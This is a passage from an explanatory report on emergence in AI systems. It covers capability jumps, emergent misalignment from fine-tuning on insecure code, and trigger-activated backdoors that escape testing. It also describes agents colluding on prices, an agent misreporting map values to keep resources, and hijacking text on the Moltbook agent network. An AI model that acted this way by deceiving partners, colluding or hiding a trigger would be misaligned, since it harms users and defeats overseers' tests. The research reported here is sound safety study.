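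Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered school mathematics and examinations in many subjects, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right option. Another smooth measure had already begun to improve before the threshold, although they say this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. The figure of 2.2 comes from one mixture of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers can't simply reuse it.

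Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly, with few in between, much as the trail model predicts for medium-sized colonies of Pharaoh's ants.

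A steady rise in the chance that training succeeds can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a successful training run scores 90%, a failed one scores zero, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90% between the second size and the third. A company that trains only one model of each size will see a jump wherever a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size.

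Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a small version of Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset some of its final layers in 80 random ways and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Much of the difference was whether a copy had learned the fairly modest skill of answering in the multiple-choice format. The split remained under a smooth measure, so the scoring method hadn't caused it. The addition experiments also showed a real threshold, with successful runs appearing suddenly once models had three layers, although it took larger models for most runs to succeed.

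In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a network at such a moment. They studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. A model can do this with two of its attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. One head records which token came before each one, and the other finds the earlier match and copies what followed. The ability appears only once both heads are working.

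To check this, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. The earlier version then gained most of the missing performance. The jump came at different times with different random seeds, and it never came in some of the smallest models. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average and more reliably. These results explain a sudden ability in terms of the parts that produce it, as Deneubourg's formula does for ants at a fork, but only for very simple abilities in models with at most 410 million parameters.

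Berti and colleagues' survey describes a study by other researchers that compared the scores of 1,186 public models on six tests and of 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp jump on any of the twelve. Although this seems to be contrary evidence, smooth averages are what we would expect from Zhao and colleagues' results, because an average over thousands of models trained in different ways would hide jumps that happen at different sizes in different models.

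The dispute was not fully settled by late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which of the rest reflect real changes inside the model. A chapter of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks researchers to specify the series of models, the questions and the scoring rule before they call a jump real. Many early claims would have been clearer with these details.

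### Emergent capability or emergent intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a steep accuracy curve can't show emergence without evidence of new coarse-grained representations inside the network. Researchers trained OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appeared to form an internal representation of the board, which may qualify. But another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. The copying heads in Pythia are better evidence of a mechanism, because changing them changed what the model could do.

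Krakauer and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that language models show at best emergent capability, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven. By intelligence they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas, which people often carry from one subject to another by analogy. The inverse square law, for example, helps describe gravity, electric forces and sound. They write that a gifted mathematician is not just "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". A calculator has plenty of capability but no intelligence in their sense, because it can't adapt its method for one kind of problem to another.

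Mathematics has since become a good test of the verdict. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. OpenAI published the solution with a computer-checked proof. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Krakauer and colleagues had worried that apparent abilities might rest on memorised examples, but no model could have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist. Finding a new proof also means choosing between approaches and combining ideas, which no calculator does, so the comparison with calculators looks much weaker than in 2025. The models may still have had help with the ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent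 Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The proofs give less support to the claim that models do more with less. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. But mathematicians had also worked on the problem for decades, so it had taken a lot of human effort too. We can't tell from a proof whether the system that found it used a few powerful ideas or an enormous search. Emergent intelligence is still unproven by Krakauer and colleagues' definition, but that definition now excludes systems that can do some of the hardest intellectual work.

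The standard risk argument doesn't depend on this definition, because its third premise is about what systems can achieve. A system that took control by brute force would be just as dangerous as one that did it efficiently. Krakauer and colleagues expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones. Efficiency would matter mainly to people trying to stop such a system, because a project that needs 10,000 agents is easier to notice and shut down than one that needs a laptop.

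### Bad code and bad character

A capable system might still have harmless aims, so the argument also depends on how training affects a model's goals and values. The best-known surprising effect is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and other researchers first reported in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment and adds new ones.

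The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions, praised Nazi ideology and said AI should enslave humans.

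To measure this, the team asked a selected set of open-ended questions and had another copy of GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted human values. Answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned, and the team left out incoherent ones. The original model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time and the fine-tuned one 20%. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while the small GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect. The questions were chosen to reveal the problem, so these rates don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

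Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. The second comparison is the most informative because only the reason for writing the code changed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the intention the examples suggest. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, and a model that learns to act like that assistant may be malicious elsewhere too.

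As with the system that learned to find red doors, two lessons fit the training examples equally well: "write insecure code" and "be malicious". That doesn't explain why the model so often learns the broader one. Some follow-up work suggests that the change inside the model can be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that other researchers produced the effect with a single tiny adjustment to a network's weights, of the simplest kind that fine-tuning methods allow. That would make sense if the model had already learned from its training text what a malicious character is like and needed only a small change to act like one.

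*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training to behave well. If that were the whole explanation, insecure code should not have this effect on a model without such training. But Betley and colleagues tested a base model, which had learned to predict text but had received no training in good behaviour. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The base model answered everything in code, so it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from more insecure code, but erosion still can't easily explain the difference between the two results.

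Betley and colleagues also produced the effect without code, by training a model on lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to be evil. The lists often included 666 and 911. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the remaining numbers could still make a model misaligned.

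*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests a possible remedy. Training the Llama 3.3 model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it was answering. The rate fell to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method, which is a large improvement but still well above the original 0%.

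Betley and colleagues defend the word "emergent" in the supplementary notes to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They say the effect is stronger in larger models and that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted it. This fits Wei's definition fairly well, although Krakauer and colleagues would want a better account of what happens inside the models.

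It is less clear that a goal emerged. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and recommends a crime in the next isn't obviously planning anything, so the experiment is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about systems that plan. It does support the claim that good values are hard to instil, because training on one narrow task changed a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover, which surprised the researchers.

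### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that harmful abilities might also appear abruptly in large models. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI took a more reassuring lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues' work, claiming in a heading that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". That doesn't follow from their work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined results from two earlier projects and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law, though it acknowledges that better methods might change this.

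Hacking is a useful test because the stakes are high and people track it closely. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, while the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

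The ability was partly predictable. Someone who extended the earlier trend would have expected models to exploit flaws this well by about November 2026. The ability arrived seven months earlier, so anyone who had planned to finish their defences by the forecast date would have been unprepared. A sensible plan would allow for an error of at least seven months, though one case can't show how large the next error will be.

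All-or-nothing scoring better reflects the harm to an attack's victim, because an attack that gets nine of its ten steps right usually achieves nothing. If a model's success rate at each of ten steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 35% to 60%. Changing the scoring rule would not make that increase less dangerous. But scoring each step separately would give earlier warning, because it shows progress while complete attacks still nearly always fail.

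Developers might also be able to predict a new ability from changes inside the network. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each formed an attention head that keeps track of the previous token. The order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to continue repeated sequences. The head typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the training run.

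Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where the head was useful for other reasons, it also formed in ten models that could not acquire the ability, so the method gave false alarms for all ten. Waiting for a combination of signs removed the false alarms. That is encouraging, but the method works only if researchers already know which ability to look for and which parts of the network form before it, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for hacking.

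The hardest abilities and tendencies to forecast are those that nobody thinks to measure. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model's makers may not know it can do something until somebody happens to give it the right input. With emergent misalignment, forecasters had no trend to extend until someone noticed the behaviour. Even a test designed to find it can fail. Betley and colleagues made some models that misbehaved only when a user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so a tester who never included the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

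## What happens when many AI agents interact?

A developer can test an AI model thoroughly and still not know what a group of its copies will do. Since 2024, researchers have studied groups of three to more than 100,000 AI agents. Most are language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, and each has its own instructions and usually some memory. There is fairly good evidence that such groups can develop habits that no single agent has, but much weaker evidence that they form anything like a society.

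### Agreeing on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a game in which two players score points if they name the same letter. One round goes like this:

1. A program picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five rounds, including what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got.
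3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. Both agents add the round to their memories and go back into the pool.

The instructions mention only one other player, and nobody earns points for agreement across the whole group. Agents that chose at random would match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points a round (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). Early pairs usually failed to match, but then one letter began to spread, and soon every agent was using it. This happened with all four language models in the study, and groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24.

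Argentine ants settle on one of two equal branches in much the same way, and the favoured branch varies from trial to trial. The agents' choice of letter also varied, but some letters won much more often than others, sometimes because single agents already preferred them. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start, and groups always settled on it.

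Groups also showed preferences that single agents lacked. In a version with only the letters Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M. But when the researchers asked the model for its first choice 10,000 times, it picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference.

The cause lies in how the agents respond to experience. An agent that has just succeeded with a letter nearly always repeats it, and an agent that failed in its first round nearly always switches. With two letters, both habits amount to copying the last partner. Copying alone could never bring a group to agreement, because when a Q player meets an M player they simply swap letters, and the number of each stays the same. But agents with longer memories don't always copy, and they give up Q more easily than M:

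| The agent's first two rounds | Repeats its last letter, if that was M | Repeats its last letter, if that was Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded with a letter, then failed with it | 16% | 6% |
| Failed with one letter, then failed with the other | 55% | 15% |

By its third round, an agent chooses M about 56% of the time. As more agents choose M, each agent is more likely to succeed with M, which is positive feedback. A tester who tried only agents with empty memories would find no bias. The researchers found the bias in single agents by giving them the kinds of memories that agents acquire in a group, so anyone who knows which memories to test can predict the group's preference.

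### How many dissenters does it take?

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and introduced agents that always used the other one. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using, so a threshold measured on one model is a poor guide to another's. The 2% threshold was a single agent in a group of 48, while 67% is a majority. Some Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned their weaker letter with no dissenters at all.

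Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data may have included such games, and that the models may just be reproducing the known result. One model they questioned identified a coordination game and recommended repeating any choice that had worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that if every agent strictly followed this advice, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group could not agree. All the models they asked also described playing against one opponent, not a population. And a model that was reproducing a known result should not abandon an agreed letter when a few others choose a different one.

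The reply makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the outcome, but their habit of repeating what works may well come from their training. Evolution likewise gave ants the habit of following scent, but knowing that doesn't let anyone predict which branch a colony will choose.

### Following the crowd

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 small scenarios in which a group of AI agents could do harm, for example by spreading false news or shutting a member out of a shared resource.

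In the news scenario, seven agents quickly gathered popular reports, three checked specialist sources, and another summarised the evidence. The story was false, but well-known outlets had spread it widely. After five rounds of discussion, the summariser called the story true in six of ten runs. The researchers didn't run the same summariser without the crowd, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes the crowd caused.

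A debate about a faulty phone is more informative, because the researchers varied whether the majority was right. Seven agents argued for one remedy and three for another, and a moderator decided. In four runs the moderator started with the right answer but the majority was wrong, and the moderator switched to the wrong answer every time. In another four the moderator started out wrong but the majority was right, and the moderator switched to the right answer in three. So deferring to the majority helps or harms depending on whether the majority is right, as with a quorum of ants choosing a nest.

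Deference to authority had an even larger effect. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. One recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support, and the next, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. In ten runs where the researchers didn't comment on the doctor's standing, the final plan was always right. In ten more, they told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced, but also warned them that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was wrong in all ten of those runs, even though one of the two agents was supposed to check it for errors.

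### Sharing a chip and setting a price

In the scenario about scarce resources, agents A, B and C shared one computer chip. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but there was only enough money to run the chip for 20 hours. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue, but could also move one other agent to the front. When the favour was free, A and C tended to help each other and finish their jobs, and B didn't finish. When it cost $80, the alliance was brief and only A finished.

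Huang and colleagues call the alliance monopolisation, but by their own numbers it was also the most productive outcome. If nobody uses the favour, the three agents' first stages take 18 hours, which leaves too little cheap time for anyone's second stage, so no job gets finished. The alliance used exactly 20 hours (6 + 6 + 4 + 4) and finished two jobs, but B lost even the reward for completing a first stage. Banning such alliances would make the result fairer, but those two jobs would not get finished.

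Agents also colluded without being told to. When three agents sold identical goods over ten rounds, competition should have kept their prices close to cost, but prices sometimes rose or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and three of five when they were given a patient, long-term personality on top of that advice. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. The experiment shows that such agents can drift into high prices, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in a real market.

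The researchers define emergent risks as failures that nobody can predict from any single agent. Not all of their scenarios clearly meet that definition. In one, an agent that passed map information to a partner misreported 72 of 128 values, apparently to keep the better squares for itself. This failure requires only one dishonest agent and a partner that cannot check the values.

### A social network for agents

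These experimental groups were small and worked together only briefly. Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and attracted far more agents. Within days they had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos about human obsolescence and begun to invent a private language. Many people took this as evidence of emergent machine intelligence.

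Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs that people were behind the agents' posts. The agents' software wakes them on a timer, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours score 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but score 1.30. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

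None of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with agents that posted irregularly, the platform's design encouraged another, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

Timing is only indirect evidence of human prompting, because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only when it finds something to respond to will also post irregularly. Li found that irregular agents were no more likely to write promotional posts or show other signs of human prompting. The best support for the timing method comes from a security breach that shut the site for about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if their owners were watching closely. The 54.8% figure is therefore rough, but there is good reason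 to doubt the viral stories. Another investigator found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

### Did the agents form a society?

For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Half the posts that received comments got the first one within 55 seconds, so the site looked lively. But 91.4% of those who posted never returned to the discussion. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

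*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) similarly found that agents interacted but had little influence on one another. The average topic of each day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. Agents mostly ignored feedback, and none became a lasting leader.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a month of activity by 148,000 agents. It reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and even enforced them. Both results could be true if agents adapt to the discussion in front of them and then forget it. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that Moltbook agents keep no memory between sessions, which would make it hard for a norm to last. But they also found that 92.5% of communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions,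 which is hard to reconcile with strong community norms.

Over a longer period, Moltbook's statistics look surprisingly human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months. A few posts attracted very large discussions while most got little attention, and new comments on a post tailed off at about the same rate as on human sites. Upvotes were an exception, since a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but only about six times as many on Moltbook.

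Similar statistics can have different causes. De Marzo and colleagues found that the relationship between the depth and width of discussions on Moltbook matches the one on Reddit and Twitter. They found that this happens on Moltbook because reply chains stay short however many comments a discussion attracts, so the discussion can only get wider. Moltbook also copies Reddit's design, including a feed that can rank posts by votes, and that alone could make attention uneven. The population was also unstable, falling by more than nine-tenths from a peak of about 124,000 weekly active agents.

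Much of what the agents did followed instructions from a central source. Every 30 minutes, each agent's software downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the platform's instructions, and they attribute the largest swings in activity to such changes. In early February, comments reached 2.2 million in one day. A week later, they had fallen below 10,000 a day, while new posts had risen to almost 149,000. In March, a redesign of the file halved the number of posts. An observer who saw only the agents' activity might have thought these swings arose spontaneously.

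### When more agents do worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines when a team of agents does better than one agent. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, software repair and planning in a game. The study tested 260 combinations and gave each team the same total amount of computing as a single agent.

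The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, an increase equivalent to going from 30% to about 54%. When the task was planning a sequence of steps, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

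These losses occur because a single agent remembers everything it has done, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. With a fixed computing budget, every message also leaves less for the task. Teams also amplified mistakes. By the researchers' measure, the amplification was 17.2-fold when members worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

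Kim and colleagues' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they had held back to test it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is therefore better at choosing a type of team than at predicting how well the team will do. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found gains that level off or reverse as teams grow, and lists rising coordination overhead, repeated work and a lack of variety among the agents as suggested causes.

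### Coordinating or just acting alike?

Larger groups also did worse in the guessing game described in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, where agents propose numbers that must add up to a hidden total. In groups of 3 to 15, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had just over a third the odds of a group of three.

Agents that think alike make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to 100. If each guesses 5, they learn that their sum of 50 is too low, so every agent goes up to 15. The sum is then 150, and they all come down again. The group does better if some agents keep their guesses while others adjust, but agents never see one another's guesses.

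Christoph Riedl, who ran the experiment, wanted to distinguish groups with this kind of division of labour from groups whose members merely moved together. Riedl used information decomposition to measure synergy, the information about the future that agents' guesses give only in combination, and then repeated the measurement on scrambled versions of the record. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess, removing any lasting roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, so that every agent kept its own pattern but fell out of step with the rest. If the scrambled records score as highly as the real one, the score is not evidence of coordination.

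The main experiment used 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules, a third also received a personality for each agent, and a third received a further instruction to think about what the other agents might do. All three conditions showed some synergy, but the guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the whole group's next error only in the groups with the further instruction. The agents in those groups also differed from one another most consistently.

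Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. On one of the main tests of emergence, only about 3.5% of the groups gave a significant result individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Riedl got a significant overall result only by pooling all the groups. The instruction to think about others also did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Groups did better when their members both worked toward the same goal and played different roles, but neither alone predicted success.

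Riedl and Rosas compare the instruction to a control quantity that moves a group from a chaotic state to a stable one. The experiment had only two settings, with and without the instruction, so it can't show whether there is a threshold between them. Stigmergy is a closer comparison. Each guess changes the group's total, and feedback about that total changes what every agent does next. The agents can therefore influence one another without meeting, as ants do through a trail.

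### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Companies were using far larger teams by September 2026. About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In the same month, Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the system's function was still unknown.

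Both teams were centrally organised in some important ways. One company chose the problem, supplied the agents and owned the result. The Navier–Stokes proof also had to pass a computer check, which gave the agents a common standard for success. An ant has no comparable way to check whether its colony has found the shortest path.

A database search may need very little interaction between agents. If 950 agents each check a share of the records and report anything unusual, the search finishes sooner, but the result is no more emergent than if 950 clerks had divided up an archive. Human direction may also have mattered. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he thought people had probably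 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

A proof is harder to divide, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Ten thousand agents make almost 50 million pairs, so they can't all keep in touch. They could report to coordinators, who pass on useful results, or read and add to a shared set of notes. Shared notes would be a form of stigmergy, and a promising idea could attract more and more agents, as a scent trail attracts ants. We can't tell from the number of agents and the hours they worked how much OpenAI's team relied on either method. A direct test would be to keep the coordinators, cut agents off from one another's notes, and measure how much the team's performance drops.

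OpenAI's success doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that teams do badly at step-by-step planning. The researchers held the amount of computing constant, whereas a company that runs 10,000 agents uses much more of it. A reliable check on the final proof also makes it safe to try many approaches, because a wrong one wastes time but can't end up in the result.

How much extra copies help depends on how much they differ. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of finding a crucial idea, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%. If there is also a 50% chance that the underlying model has a blind spot that prevents every copy from finding the idea, the overall chance falls to about 43%, and adding more copies can't raise it above 50%.

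### How much are AI agents like ants?

The comparison between AI agents and ants works best for simple, repeated choices and worst for anything that depends on what the agents can do or who runs them.

| | Ant colonies | Groups of AI agents | Does the comparison hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group choices | A colony settles on one of two equal branches | A group settles on one of ten letters | Yes |
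| Lock-in | A colony mostly ignores a shortcut added late | A shared letter can persist until enough agents dissent | Often, but the threshold varies widely between models |
| Individual ability | Ants use simple rules and some memory | Agents can reason, plan and mislead | No |
| Variety | Nestmates differ in experience and standards | Agents are often copies of one model | Only partly |
| Communication | Ants use scent and touch | Agents can exchange any sentence | No |
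| Control | No ant directs the colony | One company or file may direct every agent | Usually not |

Groups of more capable agents are harder to predict from a short list of rules. An ant on a trail can't decide to deceive its nestmates about the food, but the agent with the map did something very similar. More capable agents can also recognise a problem that would trap ants. In the guessing game, larger models often escaped the cycle in which the whole group overshot, while a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) mostly did not.

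Ant colonies make reliable decisions partly because their members' judgments vary. A quorum of ants rejects most poor nests because its members judge the site separately. Suppose ten copies of a model are as fallible as the ants in the earlier quorum example, but all judge a poor site the same way. They will accept it 30% of the time instead of about 5%, and nine of the ten votes will add nothing. Real copies differ somewhat, because their answers involve chance and their memories diverge, but an engineer who counts them as ten independent opinions will be overconfident.

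Language lets a group change course much faster than scent does. In the medical scenario, a comment about one doctor's experience changed the outcome from always right to always wrong. Outsiders can exploit this. According to an analysis that Li cites, 2.6% of content on Moltbook contained text meant to hijack the agents that read it.

The most useful difference for safety may be that people can control how AI agents interact. Evolution set the rules by which ants respond to each other, but *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design the corresponding rules for AI agents. Designers can decide which agents see each other's work, in what order they act and what they remember. If a rule causes trouble, designers may be able to change it for every agent at once, as Moltbook did by editing a file. Anyone who gained control of that file could also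 change the rules for every agent.

Asking agents to behave well is less effective. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when the rules still rewarded such behavior. Pierucci and colleagues cite other research in which collusion fell when an outside system enforced the rules. On Moltbook, agents ignored a request to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist their software ran.

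## Can a group of AI systems become an agent with aims of its own?

When groups of Llama agents played the letter game, they came to favour M, although a single new agent had no preference. That was a habit of the group, but nothing suggested the group was trying to reach M. Collective agency is a stronger property, which a group has if people can usefully describe it as one agent with aims of its own. If AI systems formed such a group, the standard risk argument could apply to the group as well as to its members, and a developer who tested each member separately could miss the danger.

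### A court that disagrees with its judges

Philosophers have mostly studied this question in groups of people. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises the conditions for this as having some representation of the world, some motivation, and a way of processing the two, even if the group's members don't have the same beliefs or desires.

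A group's view is not always the sum of its members' views. List illustrates this with a court case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
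| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, and all three judges accept the law. But the majority's answers contradict the law, because each condition for liability has majority support and liability does not. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the two conditions and then applies the law, even though two of the three judges think the defendant should win. If the law had three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, a court that voted on the conditions would hold the defendant liable even though every judge thought the defendant should win.

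Such contradictions needn't be rare. If the judges answered the first two questions by tossing coins, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%, would produce a contradiction. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) refers to their earlier proof that the case illustrates a general problem with collective decisions on connected questions.

AI systems that vote can run into the same problem. Suppose a company releases a program only if it is both secure and accurate, and three AI reviewers answer as the judges did. If a tester asked each reviewer whether to release the program, two would say no, but a system that took a majority vote on each condition would release it.

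The court still has no aim of its own, so having a view that differs from its members' views isn't enough to make a group an agent. Philosophers also disagree about how literally to take group agency. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with an evolutionary one, and asks in the subtitle whether groups really exist.

### Predicting how a group responds to change

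Jørgensen and colleagues avoid much of that dispute by looking only at behaviour. They count a group as one agent if treating it as a single rational agent with a goal predicts what it does. The prediction must also hold when somebody intervenes, for example by changing what an action leads to, because a record of past behaviour usually fits many different goals. In simplified form, the requirement is

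τ(what the members do after change y) = what the single agent does after change ω(y)

Here τ summarises the members' behaviour, and ω translates the change into the simpler model's terms. This is much like Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining a cellular automaton, with interventions added.

One of the paper's examples is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses an action, and its only goal is to get a high prediction from the critic.

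Suppose action A leads to state 1 20% of the time and action B leads to it 70% of the time, and both otherwise lead to state 0. State 1 gives a reward 90% of the time and state 0 gives one 10% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor chooses A. A single agent that sought the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities. The actor and critic together therefore count as one reward-seeking agent, although neither has the reward as its goal.

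Two agents that share a goal, on the other hand, may not count as a single agent. Suppose both receive 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. They would both switch to 1 if each expected the other to adapt. So sharing a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for several AI systems to act as one agent.

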